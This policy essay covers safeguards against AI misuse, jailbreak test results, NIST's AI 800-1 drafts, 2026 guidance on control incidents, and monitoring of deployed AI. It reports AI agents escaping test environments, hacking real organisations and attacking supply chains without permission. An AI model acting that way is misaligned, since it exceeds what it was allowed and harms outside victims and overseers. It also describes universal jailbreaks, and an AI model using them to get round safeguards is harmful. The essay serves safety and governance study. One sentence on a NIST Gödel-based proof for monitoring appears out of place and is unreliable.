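1. It states what the safeguards must achieve, against whom and on what assumptions. "Users may not carry out cyberattacks" is only a rule for users. A requirement would be that the safeguards prevent criminals with ordinary accounts from using the model to carry out cyberattacks.
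2. It lists the safeguards it plans to use. These may prevent harmful behaviour, keep attackers out altogether or keep the other safeguards effective over time.
3. It collects evidence that they work, for instance from red teams, fixed sets of test requests and automated attacks. Outsiders should gather some of the evidence or assess it.
4. It plans regular new tests, because people keep discovering jailbreaks after release.
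5. It decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, writes down why, and ideally lets outsiders criticise the reasoning.

Starting with the requirement makes it harder for a company to run whatever tests are convenient and then announce that its model passed. However, the company also writes the requirement. If it promises only to stop casual users, a safeguard that any patient amateur could get past will meet the requirement. An institute therefore has to review the requirement as carefully as the test results. The procedure also doesn't cover theft of the model's weights, so developers need separate guidance on that.

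### An example of a safety case

The last step calls for the kind of argument that engineers in other dangerous industries call a safety case. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes the British defence ministry's definition, which begins "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". The simplest safety case for an AI model is that it lacks the ability to do serious harm. Once a model has that ability, the developer has to argue that the safeguards are adequate.

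*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through such an argument for an imaginary company. Its main claim is that the protected model does not raise the expected harm above a stated threshold. Three further claims support this: that the model could exceed the threshold only by helping novices along one particular route to a large attack, that the safeguards and the company's response keep that risk below the threshold, and that the safeguards will stay in place. A critic can then challenge one claim at a time. The first, for example, rests mainly on experts' assessment of what the model can do.

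The company defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and counts an attempt only if that person spends more than two weeks on it. Specialists then write requests that such a person would likely make. A red team tries to get useful answers to them from the protected model. The company grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model gives, and records how long the red team took.

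Account bans need a separate test. If the company kept banning its red team, the testers would spend less time looking for weaknesses and the results would be erratic. The company therefore tells testers when they would have been banned and adds a time penalty instead. A second team works out how large the penalty should be by trying to get past the identity checks.

Next, the company converts these times into an estimate of risk:

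expected harm per year = attempts per year × harm per success × average chance of success

It calculates this once for a world without the model and once for a world with the protected model. The difference is the harm that the model adds. In the calculation, safeguards matter only because they waste attackers' time. Suppose someone needs r answers and could get Q a day from an unprotected model. They would finish in r/Q days. If getting past the safeguards for all r requests takes E(r) days, they reach the same chance of success only after r/Q + E(r) days:

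chance with safeguards after (r/Q + E(r)) days = chance without safeguards after r/Q days

In a made-up example, someone needs 300 answers and can get ten a day from an unprotected model, which would take 30 days. If safeguards add 60 days, the total is 90. If nine out of ten such people would give up before then, the safeguards stop about 90% of attempts.

The company keeps testing after release. In the example, it pays people who report jailbreaks, updates its filters every 24 hours and promises to correct a dangerous weakness within a month. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. With their example figures, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices need time to carry out an attack. A fix within a month could come too late for an attack that takes three days, and the team leaves such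 fast threats to future research. The method is also harder to apply to cyberattacks that can take hundreds of forms, because no short list of requests represents them all.

### Working out the remaining risk

A simplified version of the calculation, with invented numbers, shows which figures matter. Suppose people make 200 serious attempts at some large attack every year. Without AI, each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, which gives an average of 0.2 successes a year. Help from a new model raises the chance to 0.3%.

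| Situation | Calculation | Extra successes a year |
|---|---|---|
| The model has no safeguards | 200 × 0.2% | 0.4 |
| Safeguards block 90% of attempts from getting help | 20 × 0.2% | 0.04 |
| A fifth of the 180 blocked attackers use an equally capable unprotected model | 0.04 + 36 × 0.2% | 0.112 |
| All 180 do | 0.04 + 180 × 0.2% | 0.4 |

The safeguards appear to reduce the extra harm by 90%, from one extra attack every two and a half years to one every 25 years. If a fifth of the blocked attackers go elsewhere, the reduction is 72%, to about one every nine years.

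A developer could fairly object that 0.072 of the 0.112 extra successes come from someone else's model. It could also compare the outcome with not releasing its own model at all. If a fifth of all 200 attackers would then have used the other, unprotected model, AI would have caused 0.08 extra successes anyway, so the release adds only 0.032. This marginal risk is the right figure for judging this one release, but a government that has to prepare for attacks needs the total of 0.112.

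Few of the inputs are measurements:

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 200 attempts a year | A guess, based on past cases and expert opinion |
| 0.1% chance of success without AI | A guess |
| 0.3% chance with AI | Partly measured, in studies of harmless substitute tasks |
| 90% of attempts blocked | Red teams' times are measurements; how long real attackers persist is a guess |
| A fifth use another model | A guess, although tests can show whether an equally capable model exists |

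Even with more testing, some of these numbers would still be estimates. By the usual statistical standards, a study would need roughly 8,000 people in each group to distinguish reliably between success rates of 0.1% and 0.3%. Researchers instead measure easier steps of an attack, where success is more common, and experts estimate what the results imply for the whole attack.

In this example, the guesses also affect the total more than the block rate does. If the safeguards fail twice as often, blocking 80% of attempts instead of 90%, the total rises from 0.112 to 0.144. If the block rate stays at 90% but twice as many blocked attackers use another model, the total rises to 0.184. So a developer could spend months measuring the block rate precisely and still know little about the total.

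Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and argue that having such a model is generally better than having none. They are right as long as nobody treats the answer as precise. The calculation is most useful for finding which assumption would change the decision. An institute can ask a developer to repeat it with less favourable guesses and see whether the risk stays below the threshold.

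### What the British tests found

The UK institute has more direct evidence about safeguards than most bodies because companies let its experts attack their systems. For the institute's 2025 tests of biological safeguards, OpenAI provided unreleased prototypes, versions of its models with some protections removed, and its internal rules on biological misuse. The testers could also read the monitoring models' reasoning and have some protections switched off to study others.

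The testers look for a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of malicious request. They count an attack as successful when it gets forbidden answers that are nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards, and they record how much expert time it took. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reported that the testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested.

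The time needed to defeat safeguards varied widely. The institute compared the safeguards against biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat those of the first system and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to defeat those of the second. The institute expects a novice would take far longer.

The UK government presented this result as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations. The figure is better evidence of what a company can achieve when it puts enough effort into preventing one kind of misuse than of progress across the industry, which it overstates. It compares only two systems, which the institute does not name, in one of the best-defended areas. Other recent systems still failed against basic, widely available attacks.

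Protection also varied within the same company's products. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the UK institute, said that breaking the safeguards took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies also said that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. The US draft noted that few people have a legitimate need for the most dangerous biological help, which may explain why the biological safeguards took longer to break.

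More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. The UK AI Security Institute used data from a public competition to compare models' scores on a difficult science test with how often attacks on them succeeded. The scores explained only about a tenth of the variation in attack success (R² = 0.097). The institute thinks the developer's effort on defences mattered most. Guideline writers therefore can't assume that safeguards will improve on their own as models become more capable.

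Later results have been mixed. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems (*Updates on AISI's work*). The hours experts need to find a jailbreak are a less meaningful measure of safety once a program can do some of the work.

The tests of GPT-5.6 that summer illustrate that a company can conclude little from defeating the attacks it already knows. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to run automated attacks on its own safeguards. The best of these attacks solved 10% of a set of hacking tasks at first, and none after OpenAI repaired the safeguards. The UK institute still found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its own tests, often within hours, and with these jailbreaks the model appeared to keep its full hacking ability. OpenAI worked to fix the weaknesses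 the institute reported, but the institute expected to find similar ones.

These testers had information that real attackers lack, such as the exact wording of OpenAI's rules and immediate feedback from its classifiers, so an outsider would probably need longer. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks four leading models by the cost of jailbreaking them reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were much cheaper to break, and costs differed more than a hundredfold across the four models. This agrees with the British finding that protection depends heavily on the company.

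### Good enough to recommend

No safeguard is unbreakable, so a more useful standard is whether it makes misuse take longer than the likely attacker will persist, without unreasonably burdening everyone else. A safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to break may stop an angry teenager with no technical training, but it won't stop a foreign intelligence service. The institute therefore has to say which attackers a safeguard is meant to stop.

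A guideline should also recommend a test for each kind of safeguard. If it only says "filter inputs and outputs", a company whose filter fails in 10 minutes complies as fully as one whose filter lasts seven hours. The institute could ask how long skilled outsiders took to get past the safeguard, what share of harmless requests it blocked, and when the test took place. Companies should report the first two figures together because they can always improve one by worsening the other. The date matters because new jailbreaks keep appearing.

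Results from the developer alone are not enough. OpenAI tested whether its models would attack nearby security systems instead of solving an assigned hacking task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Four weeks later, the UK AI Security Institute reported on its own simulations of supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that others rely on. Astra carried out these attacks without permission more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Both results can be correct because the tests were different. OpenAI based its test on an earlier incident, and developers tend to test for failures they already know about.

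Even a well-tested safeguard protects the public only until an equally capable model is available without it. In 2026 the institute found that leading open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. As more blocked attackers switch to models without the safeguard, the extra successes in the invented example rise from 0.04 a year back towards 0.4. The UK AI Security Institute calls the time gained an "adaptation buffer", during which governments and companies can strengthen other defences. An institute that recommends safeguards for a closed model should therefore also recommend what software makers, hospitals and DNA suppliers should do before open-weight models catch up.

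## Drafting, consulting and revising

Advice about safeguards can go out of date as quickly as the safeguards do. Open-weight models have recently taken four to seven months to catch up with closed ones at hacking, and consulting the public on a guideline and revising it can take about as long. An institute therefore has to decide how long to consult before it publishes. The US institute consulted twice on AI 800-1, its guidelines on misuse, and apparently never finished them. But in October 2026 it joined two other agencies in publishing guidance on AI agents that break their operators' rules, only months after the incidents that prompted it.

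### Two drafts of AI 800-1

The institute published its first draft in July 2024 and took comments until 9 September, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology opened consultation on draft guidelines*. NIST released the second draft on 15 January 2025 and reported that more than 70 experts from companies, universities and civil society had responded to the first. The second comment period ended on 15 March.

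By then the project had lost much of its political support. The institute had cited Biden's 2023 order as one of its grounds for writing the guidelines, and Trump revoked the order five days after the second draft came out. People kept commenting, and the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, sent its response in the last week of the comment period (*IST Submits Comments to a NIST Request for Information*, 2025). Twenty-one months later, NIST does not appear to have published a final version.

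Developers can still follow the second draft, and much of its advice remains sound. But it is harder to hold a company to a text that NIST never adopted. The institute's later papers on evaluation update some of the advice on testing but don't replace the advice on safeguards.

### What the commenters wanted

Several commenters wanted the guidelines to be more practical. EPIC (2024), a privacy group in the institute's consortium, called for "actionable" strategies for reducing risk. The institute responded to such requests by adding long appendices on testing, cyberattacks, and chemical and biological weapons, which probably improved the document more than any other change.

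In its response to the first draft, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed ordering the seven objectives by the stages of a model's life, from assessment before training to analysis after an incident. The US institute kept its original order and added a diagram that matches the objectives to stages of development. This was a reasonable compromise, because some of the work, such as protecting a model's weights, continues through several stages. The US institute also moved forecasting a model's abilities to the start of the first objective, so that developers consider what a model might do before they list the people who might misuse it.

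In *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, recommended separating predictable risks from those that depend on context, and adding a way to report misuse after release. The first draft already asked developers to send verified reports to incident databases, and the second added other developers as recipients. The think tank also warned that misuse could spread through networks of AI agents. No practice in the second draft deals with such networks, but US agencies addressed communication between agents in October 2026.

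The SIIA, which represents software companies, wanted more room for judgement and asked the institute to label practices "aspirational" where technical guidance was lacking. The institute's first draft had already defined every objective as "an aspirational outcome". In the second draft, the institute changed this to "a target outcome" and added a footnote admitting that current science might make some objectives hard to achieve in full. It thus accepted the SIIA's point about uncertainty but made its own aims sound firmer. It also acknowledged that a developer's size and resources might affect how it carried out the practices.

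Some commenters had already influenced the text through their research. The institute's first request for risk thresholds cited a paper by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung. Schuett and Anderljung later signed the comments from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in Oxford. The first draft also cited work by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy on responding to incidents. Researchers who publish useful work before an institute starts drafting may have more influence than those who wait for the consultation, although the institute dropped the thresholds in the second draft.

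It is difficult to tell which comments led to changes. The AI Alliance, a group founded by IBM and Meta to promote open AI development, reported that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. That is plausible, since NIST listed better advice for developers of open models among its main changes, but the list does not link changes to particular comments.

### What became weaker

NIST's list of changes leaves out several differences between the two drafts. Besides dropping the request for thresholds, the U.S. AI Safety Institute weakened its advice on several decisions that could cost companies money or embarrass them.

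| Subject | First draft, July 2024 | Second draft, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A model that no available safeguard can make safe enough | Consider major changes to the plan, or not developing the model at all | Consider major changes to the plan, including delaying development |
| A release that is too risky | Modify, delay or cancel it | Modify or delay it |
| Choice of red team | Rely on independent outside experts | Treat independence as one factor among several |
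| People who receive details of the company's risk management | Independent recipients who are able to disclose failings publicly | Other developers, deployers and organisations in the supply chain |
| Age of red-team results | State the period for which the results should hold | Consider what may become public about ways around the safeguards |

The most important change is to who receives the details. The institute had originally wanted recipients who could hold the company to account. A competitor may learn something from a company's description of its risk management, but it has little reason to expose failings that it may share.

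Other changes made the advice stronger. In the first draft, the practice on reporting concerns covered employees and contractors. The U.S. AI Safety Institute later extended it to the public. The institute also stated more plainly that safeguards are often "brittle".

The institute may have weakened the other passages in response to comments from industry, or because it expected a change of government. Readers have no way to find out. When US agencies write binding regulations through public consultation, they generally have to respond to significant objections. They don't have to do this for voluntary guidelines, but an institute could still publish a table of the main requests and why it accepted or rejected each one. Preparing the table would take a few days, and the institute would have had to explain why it no longer wanted companies to state their limits.

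### The October 2026 guidance

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many of the companies' researchers thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have occurred. By 16 October, NIST, NSA and CISA had published version 1.0 of their ten voluntary practices, apparently without releasing a draft for public comment.

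The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, adds that the guidance particularly concerns unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. This focus fills a gap in AI 800-1, because an agent can do damage during testing, before it has any users. The agencies note that companies deploying such agents may also find the practices useful.

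The agencies count an agent's significant uninstructed actions as a control incident even if the rules it broke were implicit and the actions affected nobody outside the company. A near-miss stops short of an incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Suppose a company tells an agent to attack a copy of its network, and the agent finds a password for the real one. The company has a control incident if the agent uses the password to enter the real network, and a near-miss if an engineer notices and ends the test before the agent can use it.

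The agencies distinguish control incidents, which an AI system causes, from cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system or its data. One event can be both, such as when an AI agent breaks into another company's servers. But an agent can also cause a control incident without a cybersecurity incident, for example by making an unauthorised payment, contacting outsiders without permission or moving machinery in a way its operator did not allow.

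What counts as "significant" remains a matter of judgement. The agencies want each organisation to set criteria for incidents and near-misses and to score their severity, but they leave further work on severity scores for later. Until a common scale exists, one company may record an event as an incident while another records the same kind of event as a near-miss, so their totals would be a poor guide to which company had the bigger problem.

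The ten practices fall into five stages:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls. 2. Get the organisation and its staff ready to respond. |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Check that the monitoring works and protect it. |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Limit and stop the unwanted activity. |
| Recover | 7. Check and strengthen containment before restarting the agent. |
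| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify the government. 10. Share information publicly. |

The technical advice mostly follows ordinary security practice. Companies should give an agent only the access it needs, monitor what it does and be able to stop it quickly. They should also expect agents to find weaknesses in their environment often, so a single configuration mistake should not be enough to let an agent out. The organisational advice includes holding drills and working with independent auditors. According to Johnson, the agencies also want senior executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, and to learn about the risks before they decide.

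Auditors and executives need good information from the monitoring. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies relied almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain models in tests, because the tests produced too much data for people to read. This makes the agencies' advice to check the monitoring itself important, because if a monitor overlooks the same behaviour every time, a long series of tests will appear clean.

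### Reporting an incident

Reporting has its own stage and three practices, one for each audience, because the audiences need different information at different times. If an agent has entered a hospital's network, the hospital needs to know within hours which systems the agent reached and whether it left anything behind. The government needs to know whether other companies have had the same problem, so it can warn them. Other developers and the public can wait a little longer for an account of what went wrong.

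A public report may reveal a weakness that the victim has not yet repaired, so a sensible company would contact the victim first and agree on what to publish and when. It should not wait indefinitely for permission, though, because other organisations may have the same weakness.

The agencies also advise companies to set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents and for affected third parties to send information. A victim may notice strange activity before the company detects it, and a report is of little use if it sits in a general customer service queue for a week.

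Near-misses will probably be the hardest events to learn about. They can be very informative because they reveal weak controls before anyone is harmed, and they are likely to be more common than incidents. But reporting one may attract bad publicity, and a company that keeps quiet runs almost no risk of discovery. The institute asked developers to report "hazards" as well as incidents in the first draft of AI 800-1, but dropped the word from the second. The 2026 definition of a near-miss brings the idea back, but companies still have little incentive to report one voluntarily.

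### How the agencies wrote it so quickly

The agencies drew on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing cyber risk, and on SP 800-61, NIST's guide to responding to incidents. Many recommendations carry a code for the matching part of the framework. A company that already uses the framework can therefore add the new advice to its existing procedures, and its security staff will recognise most of the terms.

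The stages are also adapted from the framework. The agencies combined three of its six functions, governance, identifying risks and protecting systems, into a single preparation stage. They kept detection, response and recovery. They also made reporting its own stage, whereas the framework treats it as part of the response. A separate reporting stage makes sense for a new kind of incident, since other companies have few cases to learn from.

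NIST had also begun consulting on the subject by 14 May 2026, when it held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. The workshop followed a directive in the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), it covered attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The findings appeared in a report, IR 8621, which NIST announced on 2 November, about two weeks after the agencies released their guidance.

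Much of the future work that NIST identified matches the October practices, including resources to help model developers prepare for incidents, better monitoring and evidence collection, and information sharing. This suggests that the agencies used what NIST had heard in May, although standard cybersecurity advice would have led them to many of the same subjects. The workshop also raised problems that remain unsolved. NIST still plans to update SP 800-61 and clarify how developers, deployers and users should divide their responsibilities.

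Saul (2026), who manages the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers respond to incidents, also emphasises preparation. Saul's slides on NIST's website recommend that organisations list the accounts their software uses, map where their data goes, record how their systems fail, and decide in advance what they could isolate without stopping essential work. In Saul's view, the teams that respond well "did the governance work when it was boring". Similarly, the agencies could publish quickly in October because they already had a decade of cybersecurity guidance and a recent workshop to work from.

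### The criticism about victims

*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 3 December 2026) criticised the guidance for leaving victims "dangerously exposed". One of the ten practices is coordinating with affected parties, and the channel for outside reports is partly for their benefit, so the criticism is too harsh if it means that the agencies forgot about victims.

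The criticism is more convincing as a complaint about the agencies' choice of audience. They set out to help the frontier AI industry, and their stated audience is organisations that train, evaluate or deploy agents. That excludes a hospital that discovers an unknown agent in its network. The hospital can treat the event as an ordinary break-in and follow SP 800-61, but it may never learn that the intruder was an AI agent from a test. This matters because the company running the test may have a detailed record of everything the agent did. Unlike a criminal, the company could share that record, which could save the hospital weeks of investigation.

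Victims also depend on the company's goodwill, because the practices are voluntary. The agencies cannot change that with a guideline, but they could add a page for victims that explains how to recognise an AI agent, which records to keep, whom to contact and what to ask the company for. Public consultation might well have produced this suggestion before publication. Companies can usually give an agency their views informally, but people don't know in advance that they will be victims of an incident, so somebody else has to speak for them.

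### Between a guideline and a standard

Formal standards take even longer than AI 800-1 did. An international standard often takes about three years, because committees of experts from many companies and countries have to agree on the wording. In 2025 NIST began a pilot project to shorten the process with "zero drafts". NIST staff collect ideas from anyone interested, write a zero draft and pass it to a private standards organisation as a starting point. Early topics included documentation for datasets and models, and testing of AI systems.

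A committee usually finds it easier to correct a draft than to write one from scratch. Zero drafts can also help people who cannot attend years of meetings, since they can send NIST their suggestions at the beginning. However, the standards committee may change anything afterwards, and the people with time to attend will have the most influence on the final wording. The agency that writes the zero draft also has considerable power over the outcome, because committees tend to argue about what a draft says and overlook what it omits.

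Britain is taking a similar approach, starting with the companies. Four days before the American guidance appeared, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out a plan to develop good practice with AI developers and others, which could later inform formal standards. The institute explained that progress in AI had outpaced several existing practices and that risks now emerged earlier, while companies were still developing their models. It does not intend to impose requirements. Working with developers first should produce advice they can follow, but developers may also steer the institute towards what they already do.

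Japan AISI has been more cautious. Version 1.0 of its summary on responding to AI incidents, written for senior managers, security teams and policymakers, explains why organisations need to prepare and what they should consider. The institute states that the summary does not offer a list of best practices. This is an honest way to publish early on a subject with little evidence, but a security team that has to write a procedure soon will get more help from the American list.

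### When to consult first

Fast publication makes the most sense when harm is already occurring and the advice adapts methods people have used for years. The October guidance met both conditions. Limiting an agent's access is unlikely to become bad advice, and a company that sets the limits too tightly can easily loosen them later.

Consultation is more valuable when a recommendation is expensive, hard to reverse or dependent on value judgements, such as how much risk the public should bear. Definitions also deserve extra care because other people copy them. If companies put the term "control incident" in their contracts and legislators put it in laws, the agencies will find it hard to change the definition, even if the word "significant" in it turns out to be too vague.

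An institute can also publish first and consult afterwards. It could release a short version 1.0, ask for comments at once and promise a revised version within six months. Readers could use the advice in the meantime, and commenters could describe what happened when they tried it. However, the institute might lose interest after the first version, or companies might build their procedures around it and resist changes. The institute can reduce this second problem by saying at the start which parts it is least sure about. In October the agencies did some of this by listing areas for future work and warning that new technical solutions would change the details.

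### How guidance goes stale

Guidance can become outdated without anyone noticing as the technology changes. One sign is that new models do well on all the tests the guidance recommends. By the time of the second draft, for example, the best models often did well on easy chemical and biological tests.

Another warning sign is that serious incidents fall outside the guideline's scope, as the escapes of summer 2026 fell outside that of AI 800-1. A gap between the advice and ordinary practice is also a sign. If Painter's account is right, a guideline that assumes people read the records of every test no longer describes what frontier companies do. The institute then has to decide whether to defend the old practice or explain how to make the new one safer.

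Legal references and names also go out of date. The order behind AI 800-1 has been revoked, and the institute has been renamed. These changes don't make the technical advice wrong, but they make people doubt that anyone is maintaining the document.

### Version numbers, review dates and annexes

NIST gives its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework a two-part version number. The first part changes with major revisions and the second with minor ones, and a table records the date and nature of each change. Anyone who cites the framework in a contract can therefore specify a version and check later what has changed. NIST expects to review the framework formally, with input from the AI community, no later than 2028.

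A review date five years away suits general principles, but it is much too late for advice on particular tests or attacks. An institute can put the stable principles in a main text and the details in annexes that it replaces more often. CISA's *Cross-Sector Cybersecurity Performance Goals* (2022) has a comparable structure. It sets out a short list of priority practices for all critical infrastructure, which CISA promised to update regularly. CISA also planned to work with other agencies on additional goals for each sector, so that they could add a goal for hospitals without renegotiating the list for power stations.

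AI 800-1 already has roughly the right structure. Its seven objectives could last for years, because developers will need to anticipate misuse, test for it and respond to it for as long as they build powerful models. The appendices on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons will become outdated much faster, but the institute could replace one of them without revising the rest. This requires careful editing. In the second draft, the institute had to warn readers that some section numbers and cross-references in the chemical and biological appendix might not match the main text.

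Review dates work only if missing one has a consequence. NIST could set a review date for each appendix and have its website automatically mark the appendix as out of date if nobody has reviewed it by then. With a six-month limit, the appendices to AI 800-1 would have carried that mark since July 2025, and a developer reading them today would know to look for newer tests.

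## Making the guidance usable for developers and deployers

Even an up-to-date guideline is useless to someone who cannot follow it. For example, a hotel that rents a chatbot cannot use advice on testing a model before release, because it has no access to the model at that stage.

Readers can take different steps depending on their place in the supply chain. A frontier developer decides what goes into training and when to release the model. A company that adapts someone else's model controls its fine-tuning (additional training for a particular purpose) and its own filters. A deployer chooses the setting, the users, the data the system can reach and who oversees it. A small deployer makes the same choices as a large one, but may have nobody to read a document as long as AI 800-1, which is roughly sixty pages with its appendices.

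### One recommendation for four readers

In AI 800-1, the US institute advised developers to monitor for misuse after release, using automated scans and human review of suspicious cases. This works for a company that runs the model on its own computers, but other readers need different instructions.

Suppose a developer sells access to a model, and a software company uses it to build a booking assistant. A chain of 80 hotels and a guesthouse with six rooms both use the assistant. Fraudsters pose as guests to get booking details from it, then write to the real guests and demand a second payment.

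A single request to resend a confirmation to a new address looks harmless to the developer, which has no guest records to compare it with. The hotel can see that the address is wrong, but not that the same person has tried 300 other hotels that week.

| Reader | What it can see | How the recommendation could read |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Requests from every business that uses the model | Scan for repeated attempts to get other people's data. Have staff review suspicious cases, and warn the affected businesses within a day. |
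| Software company | Its filters and the assistants of all its customers | Log every request that reaches booking records. Repeat your misuse tests whenever the model or the filters change. |
| Hotel chain | Guest records, complaints and its own staff | Name someone to review changes to bookings every day. Record the usual number and investigate if it doubles. Decide in advance who may switch the assistant off. |
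| Guesthouse | A few guests and one inbox | Once a week, read 20 conversations in which someone asked for booking details. If one looks wrong, switch the assistant off and call the software company. |

The guesthouse's version has to specify which conversations to read. If 1% of all conversations are attempted fraud, a random 20 will include at least one attempt only 18% of the time (1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 0.18). If all the fraud is in the tenth of conversations that concern booking details, a random 20 of those will take the same half-hour to read and include an attempt 88% of the time (1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88).

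If the software company had downloaded an open-weight model instead, there might be no developer monitoring the traffic. The guideline would then have to assign that task to the software company as well, or at least warn the hotels that nobody is doing it.

### What NIST found about monitoring

Institutes that advise deployers on monitoring have little established practice to rely on. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), NIST's report AI 800-4, reviewed 87 papers and the notes from three workshops in April and May 2025. The workshops drew 33 federal specialists, 26 outside experts and 157 members of NIST's AI consortium.

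The report divides monitoring into six kinds, which cover whether the system still works as intended, whether the service runs reliably, how people interact with the system, whether it is secure against attacks and misuse, whether it complies with the rules, and what wider effects it has. The hotel fraud belongs under security, although the hotel would probably learn of it from a guest's complaint.

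As in the hotel example, one of the main problems was that no organisation could see everything. Developers often don't know how people use their models unless deployers tell them, and deployers know little about a model's training data or components. They can't always solve this by sharing records, because activity logs may contain personal data that a company is not allowed to share without consent. Workshop participants were also unsure where to report strange behaviour by a model, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw, and what to do after detecting an anomaly.

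Monitoring also costs money and often brings little benefit to the company that pays for it. One participant pointed out that customers would have to want the feature enough to pay for it. Asking users for feedback is cheap, but participants expected that most users would ignore pop-up surveys and that the unhappy ones would answer. Some employers did not know which AI systems their staff were using, because staff used personal accounts and devices.

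Rao and colleagues collected opinions about what is difficult, so an institute can't learn from their report how common or serious each problem is. Deployers were also in the minority. At the largest workshop, about 84 of the 157 participants described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distribution platforms. Participants could choose more than one role. The workshops took place a year before the escapes of 2026, but NIST has still not settled the participants' basic question of who should monitor.

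An institute should tell deployers to begin by listing the AI tools their staff use, because they can't monitor tools they don't know about. Deployers also need a record of normal use, a level of change that triggers a review, and the name of someone to contact, none of which they get from an instruction to "monitor continuously".

Some of the advice that would help deployers most has to go in the guideline for developers. Participants struggled to keep up with new releases from their suppliers, and a hotel cannot retest its AI assistant after an update it wasn't told about. Developers should announce changes in advance and describe what might behave differently. Deployers will continue to need this notice. NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof in support of continuously monitoring and updating AI systems, which extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI.

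### Tables of duties, templates and comparisons

Institutes cannot write a separate guideline for every kind of company, but they can help readers find the parts that concern them, such as by including a table that assigns duties to each kind of organisation. Japan's *AI Guidelines for Business*, which two ministries published in April 2024, has a table with columns for developers, companies that provide AI services and businesses that use them. NIST's AI 600-1 lists the relevant roles under each group of suggested actions.

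A table like this makes gaps easy to spot, because an empty cell means nobody has the job. It works less well for shared duties. If the developer, the software company and the hotel all have "monitor for misuse" in their columns, each can assume another is doing most of it. The table should also list what each must pass on to the others.

Templates help companies that know what to do but not how to record it. The EU's Code of Practice includes a Model Documentation Form for developers to describe their models. The form marks which items are for the AI Office, which for national authorities and which for companies that build on the model. A company that adapts models can therefore expect the same kinds of information from each supplier that uses the form. However, a company can complete any form without changing anything else it does.

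Comparison tables, or crosswalks, are for companies that work in more than one country. In 2024 Japan and the United States published two crosswalks between the Japanese business guidelines and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the first comparing their terms and the second their contents. A Japanese company with American customers can use them to find out which of its existing procedures also cover the American recommendations. Matching sections deal with the same subject, but the recommendations in one may go much further than those in the other. Crosswalks also need updating whenever either document changes, and NIST has been instructed to revise its framework.

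### Adding AI to existing security work

Companies with a security department can add AI to the work they already do. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, the basis for the October guidance on AI agents, lists outcomes that an organisation should achieve, and a "profile" adapts the list to a particular situation. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is a draft profile that covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. It leaves broader risks such as bias and fairness to NIST's AI framework (American Banker, *Banks get new federal guidance on AI cyber risks*).

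The draft contains more than 70 pages of tables and drew over 1,400 comments. According to NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), the draft's three priority levels, the lowest of which was called "foundational", confused many readers. Readers also disliked the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which NIST had used wherever it found nothing specific to AI. Some worried that the phrase could hide new dangers, such as the theft of model weights. NIST proposed replacing it with the clumsy but clearer "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified".

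NIST also preferred to drop the priorities. Its reasons are good for a document with so many kinds of reader. A hospital and a shop have different priorities, a company that combines two profiles may find that their priorities conflict, and a manager may refuse to pay for a measure that NIST has put in the lowest group. But a firm with one IT employee needs priorities more than anything else. NIST could leave the main tables unranked and publish short ranked lists for particular readers. It already has a quick-start guide that introduces small businesses to the general framework.

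Small firms may also get help from AI. *NIST Releases Draft AI Guide for CSF Analysis* (Vance, 2026) describes a draft guide to using AI for analysis and profiles under the Cybersecurity Framework. A chatbot could turn 70 pages of tables into a list for a guesthouse in minutes, but the guesthouse would have nobody able to notice if something important was missing.

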